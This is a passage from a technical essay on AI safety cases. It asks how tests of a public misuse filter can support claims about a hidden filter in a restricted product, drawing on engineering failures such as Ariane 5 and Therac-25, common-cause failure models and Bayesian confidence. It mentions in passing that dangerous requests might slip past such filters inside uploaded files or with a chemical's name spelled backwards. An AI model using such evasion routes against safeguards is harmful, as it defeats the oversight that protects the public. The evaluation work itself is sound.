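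Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater offers evidence that a claim is false, such as a customer's report that the restricted product answers most dangerous requests. An undermining defeater attacks the quality of the evidence, for instance by showing that the evaluator counted the model's own refusals as blocks by the filter. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference from the evidence to the claim. Most doubts about surrogates are undercutting. For example, the public filter did stop 97 per cent of the requests, but the restricted product may differ.

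### The public filter as a short argument

For the running example, suppose the evaluator can see the public filter's verdicts. The evaluator draws 1,000 requests at random from a defined set of dangerous ones, and the filter blocks 970. The argument then reads:

- *Subclaim:* The public filter stops at least 95 per cent of the defined set.
- *Side-claim:* The restricted product's filter, in the conditions where customers use it, is equivalent to the public filter with respect to this property.
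- *Parent claim:* Therefore the restricted product's filter stops at least 95 per cent of the defined set.

At least six defeaters threaten the side-claim.

| Subject | Defeater | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The restricted product runs an older or newer filter | Release records for both products, and proof of which version each is running |
| Settings | The restricted filter has a looser threshold or covers fewer kinds of request | Both sets of settings, showing that the restricted ones are at least as strict |
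| Inputs | Customers send files, images or languages that the public service does not accept | A list of the inputs each product accepts, and tests of the filter on every extra kind |
| Surrounding system | Some requests bypass the filter, or the product keeps answering when the filter is down | Design documents, logs with a verdict for every request, and a test with the filter switched off |
| Attacker | Customers have more attempts, skill or inside knowledge than the evaluator had | Account limits for both products, and tests by skilled attackers with the same number of attempts |
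| Date | The developer changed one of the filters after the tests | A dated log of changes, and a rule about which changes require new tests |

The evaluator may be able to refute the settings defeater even if the settings differ. If the developer's records show that the restricted product has the stricter threshold and everything else matches, the difference favours the parent claim. If the records show that the restricted product runs last year's filter, however, the version defeater stands, and the evaluator needs either tests of that filter or an analysis showing that the changes since then do not affect the claim.

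Several of the defeaters would remain even if the two filters were proved to be the same program. Suppose customers would send a fifth of the dangerous requests inside uploaded files, which the public service does not accept, and the filter stops only 60 per cent of those. If it still stops 97 per cent of the rest, it stops 89.6 per cent overall, well short of 95 per cent.

Small doubts about each defeater also add up. Barrett and colleagues calculated that, for a fragment of a safety case with seven components that all had to hold, 95 per cent confidence in the whole required 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who was 95 per cent sure of having answered each of the six defeaters would be only about 74 per cent sure of having answered them all, assuming the doubts are independent. These figures are rough, and Barrett and colleagues report that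 Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute values and recommend using them to compare arguments or to decide where more work would help most.

### Proxy tasks in the cyber inability template

Published safety cases for AI already use substitution, though they often replace a task rather than a system. The template by Goemans and colleagues covers cyber-attacks and sets out an inability argument, an argument that an AI system could not cause a certain harm even without safeguards. They start from the objective that the system should pose no unacceptable cyber risk, and identify the easiest ways it could do harm. One is helping a technical non-expert find or exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. They then choose proxy tasks that require the same skills, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver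 breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They also specify how to measure the system's performance on those tasks.

The substitution replaces "the system is poor at discovering vulnerabilities" with "the system fails this set of vulnerability-discovery tasks". Its side-claim is that the tasks and test conditions represent the real world. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers support this side-claim with expert opinion or baseline experiments.

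The evaluator in this template tests the same AI system that the developer plans to release, so the evaluator doesn't need to show that two systems match. An evaluator of the restricted filter has to show both that the set of 1,000 requests represents real misuse and that the public filter represents the restricted one. Showing one does not establish the other. The template also deliberately excludes safeguards. A claim about a hidden filter belongs in what Goemans and colleagues call a control argument, an argument that safeguards prevent harm the system might be capable of causing.

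Barrett and colleagues extended part of the template with a bolder substitution, using invented figures. They used the claim that no novel cyber-attack in the past caused losses above $1 billion within seven days of its detection to support the claim that no novel attack using AI will do so. The two kinds of attack differ in the use of AI, which is what prompted the safety case, and an AI system might make attacks faster or more numerous. Barrett and colleagues do not present the fragment as a strong argument, but it shows how much a side-claim may have to cover when past events are the surrogate for future ones.

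### A diagnostic tool with a new interface

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to the problem of the hidden filter. Lee, Zhu and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and classified the kinds of claim, argument and evidence in AI safety cases. One category, analogical reasoning, justifies a system's safety by comparison with similar systems, data or operating environments that have already been validated. They consider it useful early on, when there are few test results for the new system, but warn that the conditions for similarity need careful justification and that analogies weaken as systems diverge in architecture or context.

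They distinguish analogical reasoning from inductive reasoning, which generalises from test results. In one of their inductive examples, a new version of a language model meets or exceeds the safety benchmarks of two predecessors that had run safely for over a year. The developer in that example has tested the new version, whereas in an analogical argument the developer may have no results for the new system.

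Their example of an argument by analogy concerns an AI tool that helps doctors make diagnoses. The new tool has the same model architecture and data validation pipeline as an older one that hospitals have used safely for two years. The argument is that the new tool is safe because only the interface has changed and all the core safety features are identical.

The inference is weak as it stands. An architecture is the general design of a model, and two models with the same architecture can behave very differently if developers train them on different data. Saying that only the interface has changed may imply that the trained model is the same, but the developers would need to state and prove this in the safety case. Two years of safe use is also weak evidence unless someone would have noticed and recorded the tool's mistakes.

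The interface is a more serious problem, because it can affect safety by itself. Suppose the model flags 90 out of every 100 tumours. The old tool displays a large warning over the scan, and doctors act on 88 of the 90. The new one puts the warning in a separate tab, and doctors act on only 60. Doctors now act on 28 fewer tumours in every 100, although the model is just as accurate. Lee and colleagues state the principle behind this objection earlier in the same paper: nobody can assess safety properties independently of the surrounding system, including tool interfaces and the way people work with them.

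The example would be sounder with a narrower conclusion. If the trained model, the validation pipeline and the patients are all the same, the old tool's record can support the claim that the new tool's model flags about as many tumours. The claim that doctors will respond to the warnings equally well needs separate evidence from a trial in which they use the new interface. "Safe" is too broad a conclusion to rest on one substitution because it covers both claims and many others.

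Lee and colleagues also found that many comparative claims in the studies they reviewed rely on a baseline system whose level of assurance is unstated. In those cases even the subclaim is in doubt, because a perfect match with an older tool shows little if nobody knows whether that tool was safe.

### Black holes and their substitutes

Philosophers of science disagree about whether testing a substitute can ever confirm a claim about something nobody can reach. Their main example is Hawking radiation, a faint glow that Stephen Hawking predicted black holes should emit. Experimenters cannot experiment on a black hole, so some build "dumb holes". In a dumb hole, a fluid flows faster than sound, so sound waves cannot escape, much as light cannot escape from a black hole. The equations for the two systems have the same form and predict a counterpart of Hawking radiation in the fluid.

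Physicists disagree widely about what analogue experiments can show about black holes. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) quotes one physicist who speaks of "experimental confirmation of Hawking's prediction" and another who says the experiments "won't teach us anything about black holes".

Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg, in *Confirmation via Analogue Simulation* (2017), argue that the experiments could confirm Hawking's prediction if the effect appeared in several different kinds of dumb hole. Besides matching equations, they require independent grounds for believing that the effect is universal, meaning that it does not depend on what the system is made of at the smallest scale. There are theoretical arguments that Hawking radiation is universal in this sense. If they are right, the differences between a fluid and a black hole do not change the effect, and a result from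 the fluid supports the prediction much more strongly than an ordinary analogy would.

Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, reply that this begs the question. To apply a result from a fluid to a black hole, a physicist must already assume the point in doubt, that the equations describe the black hole correctly, and no experiment on a fluid can settle that. They add that anyone who accepts confirmation from dumb holes should also accept that mere analogies can raise confidence in a hypothesis, since both rely on analogical reasoning.

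*On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (2019) argues that scientists can learn about inaccessible things, using the example of nuclear reactions in the cores of stars, which they cannot manipulate and can observe only in part. Stellar cores are a less extreme case than black holes, because particles called neutrinos escape from the Sun's core and physicists have detected them on Earth. Critics of dumb-hole experiments say that such direct evidence is missing for black holes. *What is so special about analogue simulations?* (2022) more modestly treats the inference from dumb holes to black holes as an ordinary analogy, whose strength depends on the physical similarities between them.

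Neither side thinks that a test of the surrogate can establish the substitution block's side-claim by itself. They disagree about whether the theoretical arguments for universality provide independent support or assume the conclusion. Crowther and colleagues have the stronger position where those arguments rest on untested assumptions about black holes. Their objection is much weaker if there is other evidence about the target.

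Testing more surrogates does not by itself justify the step to an untested item. Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues modelled how much support a series of different dumb holes (fluid analogues of black holes) would give to Hawking's prediction that black holes emit radiation, and found that the support levels off as the number of dumb holes grows. Similarly, an evaluator who tests many filters and finds the same weakness in all of them learns something about filters in general, but still needs a reason to think that the hidden filter is typical.

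Assurance 2.0 offers a way to tell whether evidence bears on a side-claim. One of the measures in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* compares how probable the evidence E would be if a claim C were true and if it were false:

*weight of evidence = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]*

Let C be the claim that the restricted product runs the same filter as the public service. The public filter would block 970 of the 1,000 requests whatever the restricted product was running, so this result is equally probable whether C is true or false. The ratio is therefore 1 and the weight is zero. The developer's statement that the filters are the same has some weight. If the developer would make it with a probability of 95 per cent when C was true and 60 per cent when C was false, perhaps because staff had lost track of the versions, the ratio is about 1.6. An evaluator who started at even odds would then be only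 about 61 per cent confident in C. A reliable check of the program that the restricted product is running could give a far higher ratio.

Such a check is possible for the restricted filter because people built it, keep records of it and can examine it. The evaluator can't inspect it because the developer decided to withhold access, and the developer could reverse that decision or let someone else examine the filter. A filter that exists only as a plan is closer to the black hole. There is no program to compare and no record of its behaviour, so an evaluator has to argue that any filter of the planned kind would behave like the surrogate. That argument needs support beyond the surrogate's test results, which is hard to find because small changes to software can greatly alter its behaviour.

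## What does a shared interface, component or dependency show?

An evaluator who cannot show that two safeguards are equivalent may still know that they share an interface or a component. For example, a developer's documents might show that the public filter and the restricted product's filter accept the same kind of request or contain the same classifier. Such facts support conclusions about the target, but usually narrower ones than they seem to.

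The table covers six features that a surrogate and a target may share, one at a time. A *dependency* is something both safeguards need to run but neither contains, such as a power supply or a database.

| Shared feature | Example | What it supports about the target | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Both filters take a text request and return "allow" or "block" | It accepts the same inputs and gives the same kinds of answer, so the same tests could run on both | How often its answers are right |
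| Specification | Two teams wrote filters from one list of forbidden requests | Its authors meant it to block the same requests, and a gap in the list probably affects both filters | Whether its authors carried out the specification correctly |
| Component | Both filters contain the same classifier | It contains any fault that is in the classifier, and the classifier responds in the same way to the same inputs and settings | Whether the classifier receives inputs it can handle, and what happens to its verdicts |
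| Configuration | Both filters block requests that score above 0.7 | The threshold does not cause a difference, provided the scores mean the same thing | Almost everything, if the programs differ |
| Dependency | Both filters fetch their rules from one database | A single outage or bad update can affect both at once | What it does during an outage, and how well it works the rest of the time |
| Supplier | One company made both filters | Similar methods, and similar mistakes, are more likely | Whether this particular product has the property in question |

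Evaluators can infer more from several shared features together than from any one alone. If the two filters have the same components, configuration and dependencies, and receive the same inputs, the surrogate is close to an identical copy.

### What an interface fixes

An interface specifies which inputs a program accepts, in what format, and what the program may return. Suppose both filters accept up to 10,000 characters of text and return "allow" or "block". A program that always returns "allow" or always returns "block" would follow these rules. The evaluator therefore cannot infer from the interface what share of dangerous requests the target stops.

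A shared interface helps establish the conditions of use. If the restricted product accepts only text, customers can't get a dangerous request past its filter by putting it in an uploaded image, which removes one possible objection to the comparison. The evaluator can also write one set of test requests and give it to someone with access to the restricted product.

Two programs can use the same data format but interpret the values differently. For example, a classifier might send a score from 0 to 1 to a program that blocks requests. If the classifier's developers meant the score as the probability that a request is dangerous, but the other program's developers read it as the probability that the request is safe, a request that scores 0.95 will get through when it should be blocked. In *Bayesian Reliability Assessment of Legacy Safety-Critical Systems*, Popov (2013) allows for such mistakes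 by modelling the interface as a separate part that can fail by itself. He considers an old system that receives a new sensor because the original is no longer sold, and counts any failure that neither the sensor nor the rest of the system explains as an interface failure. The sensor and the rest of the system may both have excellent records from before the upgrade, but the interface between them is new and has no record.

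### Component contracts

Good results for a component depend partly on its surroundings. Engineers can make this explicit with a contract, which has the form:

*If the surroundings satisfy assumptions A, the component provides guarantee G.*

*Assurance Cases for Block-configurable Software*, by Hawkins, Miyazawa and colleagues, applies the idea to software that engineers assemble from ready-made components. Configuration data determines how the components connect and which parameters they receive. The first part of the safety argument shows that each component behaves properly with any configuration data that meets certain constraints. A separate part shows that the data for a particular product meets them. Engineers can then reuse the first part for the next product and check only the new data.

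Their example is a program that solves quadratic equations using components such as an adder and a square-root routine. An ordinary square-root routine works only for numbers that are not negative. To solve *x² + 3x + 2 = 0*, the program needs the square root of 1, which the routine can handle. To solve *x² + x + 1 = 0*, it needs the square root of −3. The routine is the same in both cases and has no fault, but the second equation breaks its assumption that the input is not negative.

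Hawkins and colleagues prefer to calculate the constraints by working out the weakest precondition, the least demanding condition on the starting values that guarantees the program will finish with the intended result. Testing with typical configuration data would be easier, but they think extrapolating from such tests would give little confidence. Engineers also wouldn't learn from the tests which constraints new data has to satisfy. Once engineers know the constraints, they can check simple data by hand, control the process that generates the data, or have a program prove that the data complies. Proof gives the most assurance, if the data and constraints are simple enough.

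A contract could be useful for a hidden safeguard because it separates what the evaluator needs to know from what the developer wants to protect. Suppose the contract for the classifier guarantees a stated error rate for whole requests in English of up to 2,000 words. The evaluator can ask what the restricted product sends to its classifier without seeing how the classifier works. If the product cuts long documents into pieces of 200 words, the guarantee does not apply, since a dangerous request spread over two pieces may look harmless in each. The evaluator still has to trust whoever established the guarantee. No one has proved such a guarantee for a classifier that learned its behaviour from examples, so its contract rests on tests, which leave both the guarantee and the conditions under which it holds uncertain.

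Popov similarly argues that a good record in one environment does not guarantee that software will work reliably in another unless it is free of design faults, although the record can justify a higher expectation of reliability before testing starts. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 lets suppliers certify a "Safety Element out of Context", a component not tied to a particular vehicle. Popov hopes that companies will treat such a certificate as evidence of a sound development process and still assess the component where they intend to use it.

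### Ariane 5: reused software outside its range

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket lost its guidance about 30 seconds after lift-off, swerved and broke up. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's design, especially its software, was practically the same as the one already flying on Ariane 4.

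The failure began when the software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which can't hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number never came near the limit during the relevant part of the flight. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number became too large. The unit's processor then shut down, as its specification required after any error of this type. The connection between the unit and the main computer worked throughout, but the unit sent diagnostic data over it. The main computer treated this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

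The calculation served no purpose at that point, because it was meant to align the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that a late pause in the countdown would not require a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this, but the developers kept the feature to preserve commonality between the rockets. The inquiry presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

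In contract terms, the software's guarantee depended on an assumption about horizontal velocity that nobody had recorded as a limit on use. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed physical limits or large safety margins would keep the values in range. For horizontal velocity, that was true of Ariane 4 but not of Ariane 5. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so anyone comparing the unit with its specification would have found no conflict. Lions and his colleagues argued that every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of its limitations, and that such a declaration would have revealed the mismatch.

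Ariane 4's flights were good evidence that the software worked at the velocities Ariane 4 reached. Another hundred successful flights would have strengthened that evidence without testing the software at higher velocities.

The developers relied on surrogate evidence even though they could have tested the real unit under the new conditions. They subjected it to environmental tests more severe than Ariane 5 required, but never to the Ariane 5 flight sequence. In simulations of the complete flight, they replaced it with specially written software, which did not reproduce the fault. They had planned to include the real unit but decided against it in 1992, partly because they considered it already fully qualified. Lions and his colleagues accepted the technical reasons for the change, but saw "a definite risk" in assuming that separate qualification or earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the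 unit. A ground test with simulated signals from the predicted flight would have exposed the fault.

### Therac-25: a fault that other protection had hidden

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had adapted the software from an earlier machine, the Therac-6, and borrowed routines from another, the Therac-20. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks to prevent unsafe operation and independent circuits to monitor its electron beam. The Therac-25 relied largely on software for these functions.

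One of the faults appeared when an operator selected the wrong type of beam and quickly corrected the entry. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a change made in that time, leaving some parts of the machine ready for X-rays and others for electrons. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, a patient due to receive 180 rads received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000, based on later simulations, and died five months after the treatment.

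News of the accidents led Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, to examine a Therac-20 used for teaching. Its fuses and circuit breakers tended to trip when a new class of students arrived, sometimes three times in a week, and then not for months. Borger found that the students' unusual ways of editing the treatment settings triggered the same software fault. On this machine the fault was only a nuisance, because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on.

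Injuries on the Therac-20 would have given an evaluator no sign that the shared software was dangerous. The evidence was in the blown fuses, which nobody had connected with the software. Similarly, when a model refuses requests that the public filter let through, the service looks safe and people credit the filter. An evaluator judging a shared component should therefore check how often other protection was needed to prevent harm, as well as how often harm occurred.

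The Therac-25's own record was also misleading. Its software had worked tens of thousands of times before the first overdose, and the Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients with the machine over two years before its first serious accident. The operator there had become faster at entering prescriptions, so the fault probably became more likely to appear as the record of success grew. Leveson concludes in *Medical Devices* that safety is a quality of the system in which people use the software, and that reusing software with a long history of use does not guarantee safety.

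AECL's quality assurance manager told a customer that the programs for the Therac-20 and Therac-25 had started from a common base and developed independently. He apparently did not know that the Therac-25 also contained Therac-20 routines. A developer can be honestly mistaken about which products share a component, so an evaluator needs an inventory of each product's parts.

The US Food and Drug Administration required only a pre-market notification for the Therac-25, in which a company must establish that its product is substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on sale. The Therac-20 shows that a comparison of two such machines would need to cover the protection around the software as well as the software itself. Evaluators also need to find out what controls that protection. In a later article, *The Therac-25*, Leveson observes that where manufacturers still use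 hardware backups, software often controls them.

### How a shared cause defeats a backup

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference systems so that one could take over if the other failed. They had identical hardware and software, and the backup shut down a fraction of a second before the active unit, for the same reason. The inquiry criticised a culture of planning only for random hardware failures. A duplicate is a sensible precaution against such failures but does not protect against a design fault that both units contain.

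Engineers call such an event a *common-cause failure*, meaning that several items fail through one shared fault or event. The simplest way to include it in a calculation is the beta-factor model, which the risk-assessment handbook of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the NRC, describes along with more detailed ones. Let *Q* be the probability that one channel fails and *β* the fraction of its failures that come from a shared cause:

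*Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ*

The term *(1 − β)Q* covers failures confined to one channel, and *βQ* covers failures that disable every channel in the group. Two channels therefore fail together with a probability of about:

*P(both fail) = [(1 − β)Q]² + βQ*

Suppose each channel fails with probability 0.01 per demand. If their failures are independent (*β* = 0), both fail with probability 0.0001. If a tenth of each channel's failures have a shared cause (*β* = 0.1), the probability that both fail is 0.009² + 0.001, or about 0.0011, which is about eleven times as high. The shared cause accounts for more than 90 per cent of that, so halving the failures confined to each channel would reduce the total by only about 6 per cent.

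With the same numbers, if one channel fails on a particular demand, the chance that the other also fails rises from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent. If the first channel works, the chance that the other fails drops only to about 0.9 per cent.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always disables the whole group. The NRC's models use the alpha-factor method, which estimates from records how often one, two or more components fail in the same event. The handbook still allows the beta factor where information is limited. An evaluator of a hidden safeguard will usually have no record of joint failures and should try several values of *β*, since omitting it means setting it to zero. Popov points out that once analysts assume failures are independent, even very strong evidence to the contrary cannot correct the resulting error.

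A shared dependency is one source of common-cause failure. If the service that logs the filter's activity stops for an hour, the internal monitor in the running example has no record of that hour to search, however good its detection is. Such a gap in the public service's logs therefore supports the modest claim that the monitor could not search that hour either.

Evaluators have a harder time inferring how a target responds when a dependency fails. If the rules database goes down, the public filter might block every request, while the restricted product lets every request through so that paying customers can keep working. The evaluator would learn from the public service that an outage affects both products, but could easily expect the restricted product to block requests too.

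### Separate programs from one specification

N-version programming is one way to avoid the failures that a shared program can cause. Several teams write separate programs from one specification, and the system adopts the answer that most of the programs give. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that interest in the method has revived because language models make programs cheap to write. The method works best if the programs fail independently.

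In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases. They compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

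Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

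One Virginia program failed on 71 cases, and two Irvine programs each failed on all of them. If failures were independent, an evaluator would expect each of those Virginia-Irvine pairs to share far less than one failure. Another Irvine program failed on 260 cases, but no Virginia program failed on any of those. Knowing that two programs were written from the same specification would not have told an evaluator which programs failed together.

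It would not have shown how reliable each one was, either. The worst program failed on 9,656 of the million cases, while six others had no failures. An evaluator who tested one of those six and assumed that the worst program was equally reliable would have been badly wrong, even though both programs had passed their acceptance tests and their programmers believed they met the same specification.

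About half of the 45 faults affected two or more programs. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not with the limited precision of the computers. Several programmers also forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, or that testing catches unusual faults and leaves the common ones behind. A mistake in the specification would have been another source of shared failures.

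The experiment involved only one problem and programs of between 327 and 1,004 lines, and 21 of the 27 programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree courses. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. They claimed only that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict. Even so, the result is strong evidence against taking independence for granted. The errors of different AI models can be correlated too.

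In the running example, suppose another team wrote the restricted product's filter as a separate program, using the same list of forbidden requests. If the public filter worked well, the evaluator would learn little about how well the other team did its work. A failure would still be a useful lead. If the public filter misses requests that spell a chemical's name backwards, the evaluator has reason to suspect that the other team overlooked them too.

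### What the supplier's name shows

A common supplier is an even weaker link, but it suggests where to look for shared causes. American standards for nuclear risk assessment list four *coupling factors* that can make components fail together: their service conditions, their environment, their design or manufacturer, and their maintenance. The NRC handbook notes that there is no guidance on how to weigh these factors or, in particular, on when a difference of manufacturer is enough to treat two otherwise similar components as separate.

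Conversely, according to the handbook, products from different manufacturers may still have the same design. In 1998, pumps at the Sequoyah nuclear plant failed from a common cause, although some had electric motors and others had turbines. Both types used packing, a material that seals the pump's shaft, and the failures were in the packing. Similarly, two companies might sell differently named filters that contain the same open-source classifier. An evaluator who assumed from the names that the filters were unrelated would miss any fault in the classifier.

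The handbook does not recommend adding every shared subcomponent to a risk model, because there are too few recorded failures to estimate the effect. It advises analysts to treat the possible underestimate as an uncertainty. That seems reasonable for AI safeguards too. A list of shared parts can help evaluators identify causes that need investigation, even when nobody can quantify them.

### Why failures carry over better than successes

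When a test reveals a fault in a shared component, the target also contains that fault, provided it has the same component. A test without failures is less informative, because the component may be sound or the test may have missed a fault.

Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that the classifier in both filters has a certain fault. If the fault exists, a test campaign on the public filter has a 0.5 chance of revealing it. A failure that the evaluator traces to this fault raises the probability from 0.2 to 1. After a clean campaign, the probability is:

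*P(fault | no failure) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.11*

The first clean campaign lowers the probability that the target has the fault, but it is still about one in nine. A second clean campaign would reduce it to about 0.06 and a third to 0.03, as long as each had a fresh 0.5 chance of revealing the fault. Sending the same requests to the same program again would not provide a fresh chance.

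Tests that find no fault can be weak evidence of safety, as events at the Tyler clinic show. After the accident in March 1986, AECL's engineers tested the Therac-25 for a day and could not reproduce the malfunction. The clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April, and later that month it fatally overdosed a second patient. The clinic's physicist then practised with the operator until he could repeat her actions, because the fault appeared only when he edited the settings fast enough. When an AECL engineer failed to reproduce the error the next day, the physicist had to explain how quickly to type.

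Success with the surrogate also provides no evidence about faults that only the target contains. Suppose the restricted filter has an independent 0.1 probability of such a fault, perhaps in the code that connects it to the classifier. Before testing, the probability that it has at least one of the two faults is 0.28. One clean campaign on the public filter lowers this to 0.2, but further campaigns cannot lower it below 0.1.

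A favorable result can apply to more products if it comes from a proof rather than a test. If engineers have proved that a component meets its guarantee whenever its assumptions hold, the guarantee applies to every product that contains the component and satisfies those assumptions. The remaining doubts are whether the proof is correct and whether the target product satisfies the assumptions.

A failure in the surrogate counts fully against the safeguard only if the evaluator knows that the fault is in the shared part. Suppose the public filter also has a 0.3 probability of an unrelated fault in its own code, which a campaign would reveal half the time if it existed. If the evaluator sees a failure but can't trace its cause, the probability that the shared classifier is faulty rises from 0.2 to only about 0.49. Evaluators with black-box access often can't trace a failure, so the developer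 may have to do it.

When the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, assesses the significance of a deficiency, it raises the failure probability of the affected component. To allow for shared faults, it also adjusts the probability that redundant components in the same group fail together. In its experience, this potential for common-cause failure often accounts for a substantial part of the deficiency's significance.

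Even a fault that the target certainly contains may do no harm there. The Therac-20 had the same software fault as the Therac-25, but someone who tested the Therac-25 would have been wrong to conclude that the Therac-20 would also overdose patients. The restricted product might likewise have protection that the public service lacks. Suppose a flaw in the classifier lets through 30 of 1,000 dangerous requests, but staff review every answer before it reaches the customer and stop 27 harmful replies. The customer then receives at most three. The evaluator cannot see that review from the public service, so the developer would need to provide evidence that it exists and works. Without that evidence, the evaluator should report that the target probably has the fault and that the fault's consequences there are unknown.

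## How much numerical confidence can tests of a surrogate give?

A safety case often has to include a number for a safeguard's reliability, usually its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when it has to act. Tests of a surrogate can support such a number for the target, but how strongly they support it depends on the chance that the two match and on how the target would behave if they didn't.

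An interlock on a machine's door illustrates claims about rare failures better than the public filter, which misses too many requests. An evaluator can test one interlock in a workshop as often as they like, but the target is another interlock in a closed factory. The owner says the two are the same model. The evaluator wants to claim that the factory's interlock fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000.

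### Testing the target directly

Suppose first that the evaluator can test the factory's interlock directly. Assume that the interlock has the same unknown probability *p* of failing each test, and that no result affects another. In Bayesian statistics, the evaluator begins with a *prior distribution*, which spreads their belief over the possible values of *p*. They then give more weight to the values that make the observed results more likely. A uniform prior treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

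An interlock with failure probability *p* passes *n* tests in a row with probability *(1 − p)ⁿ*. Weighting every value of *p* by that probability gives:

*P(p < 0.001 | n tests without failure) = 1 − 0.999ⁿ⁺¹*

A thousand tests without failure would give only 63 per cent confidence in the claim. To reach 95 per cent, the evaluator needs 2,994.

### Why confidence stops at the chance of a match

Now suppose the owner refuses access, and the evaluator runs the 2,994 tests on the workshop interlock instead. From the owner's records, the evaluator judges that there is a 0.9 chance that the two interlocks are equivalent, meaning here that they have the same failure probability. As with the filters, tests of the surrogate do not change the chance of a match. The evaluator's confidence in the claim about the target has two parts:

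*confidence = P(match) × confidence in the surrogate + P(no match) × confidence in a target that does not match*

The first part is 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. If the evaluator knows nothing about a target that does not match and gives it a uniform prior, that target has a 0.001 chance of meeting the claim. The second part is then 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.0001, so the total is still about 0.855.

More workshop tests can raise the 0.95 towards 1, but they cannot raise the total above 0.9, ignoring the negligible 0.0001. Doubling the tests to 5,988 gives a total of about 0.898. Better records would help the evaluator more. If they raised the chance of a match to 0.99, the original 2,994 tests would give a total of 0.94.

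The same ceiling applies to the filters. After seeing the public filter block 970 of 1,000 requests, an evaluator can be almost certain that it blocks at least 95 per cent of such requests. But if they are only 61 per cent confident that the restricted product runs the same filter, and assume that a different filter would block less than 95 per cent, they can be only about 61 per cent confident that the restricted product meets that threshold.

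Separate evidence about a target that does not match the surrogate can raise the ceiling, but tests in the workshop would not supply it. For example, if the factory's only other option was a model with an even chance of meeting the claim, the ceiling would be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95.

### What 300 tests of the target add

Suppose the owner now allows 300 tests of the factory's interlock, and it passes them all. The evaluator can use the result in two ways.

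The first is to update the chance of a match. If the interlocks match, the workshop results had already made a low failure rate likely, and the probability of 300 more passes was 2,995/3,295, or about 0.909. If they do not match and the target has a uniform prior, the probability was only 1/301, or about 0.0033. The chance of a match therefore rises from 0.9 to:

*(0.9 × 0.909) / (0.9 × 0.909 + 0.1 × 0.0033) ≈ 0.9996*

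The second is to pool the tests. If the interlocks match, all 3,294 tests concern the same failure probability, and confidence in the claim is 1 − 0.999³²⁹⁵, or about 0.963. Overall confidence is therefore about 0.96.

The answer changes if the evaluator thinks a non-matching target would be an older model that fails on 0.2 per cent of demands. That model would pass 300 tests with probability 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 0.55, so passing is much weaker evidence against it. The chance of a match rises only to 0.937. Since the older model does not meet the claim, confidence is 0.937 × 0.963, or about 0.90.

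| If the target does not match, its failure probability is | Confidence before the 300 tests | Confidence after them |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 (uniform prior) | 0.855 | 0.963 |
| 0.01 | 0.855 | 0.957 |
| 0.002 | 0.855 | 0.902 |
| Just above 0.001 | 0.855 | 0.883 |

The test results are the same in every row. The uniform prior gives the highest confidence, even though it looks like the most modest assumption. It implies that an interlock that does not match would fail half the time on average, so a short test would almost certainly expose it. An interlock that only just misses the requirement is much harder to detect.

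Surrogate evidence is still valuable. The 300 tests of the target would by themselves give only 26 per cent confidence under a uniform prior. For the older model, the target would need about 800 passes to bring confidence to 95 per cent, compared with 2,994 without a surrogate. But this reduction depends on the 0.9, which comes from the evaluator's judgement of the records.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

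Evaluators can rarely justify a complete prior distribution, and the table shows how much an arbitrary choice can matter. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the evaluator states only the beliefs they can defend, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the result for the worst one. The bottom row of the table is a small example, because no other assumption about a target that does not match would give lower confidence.

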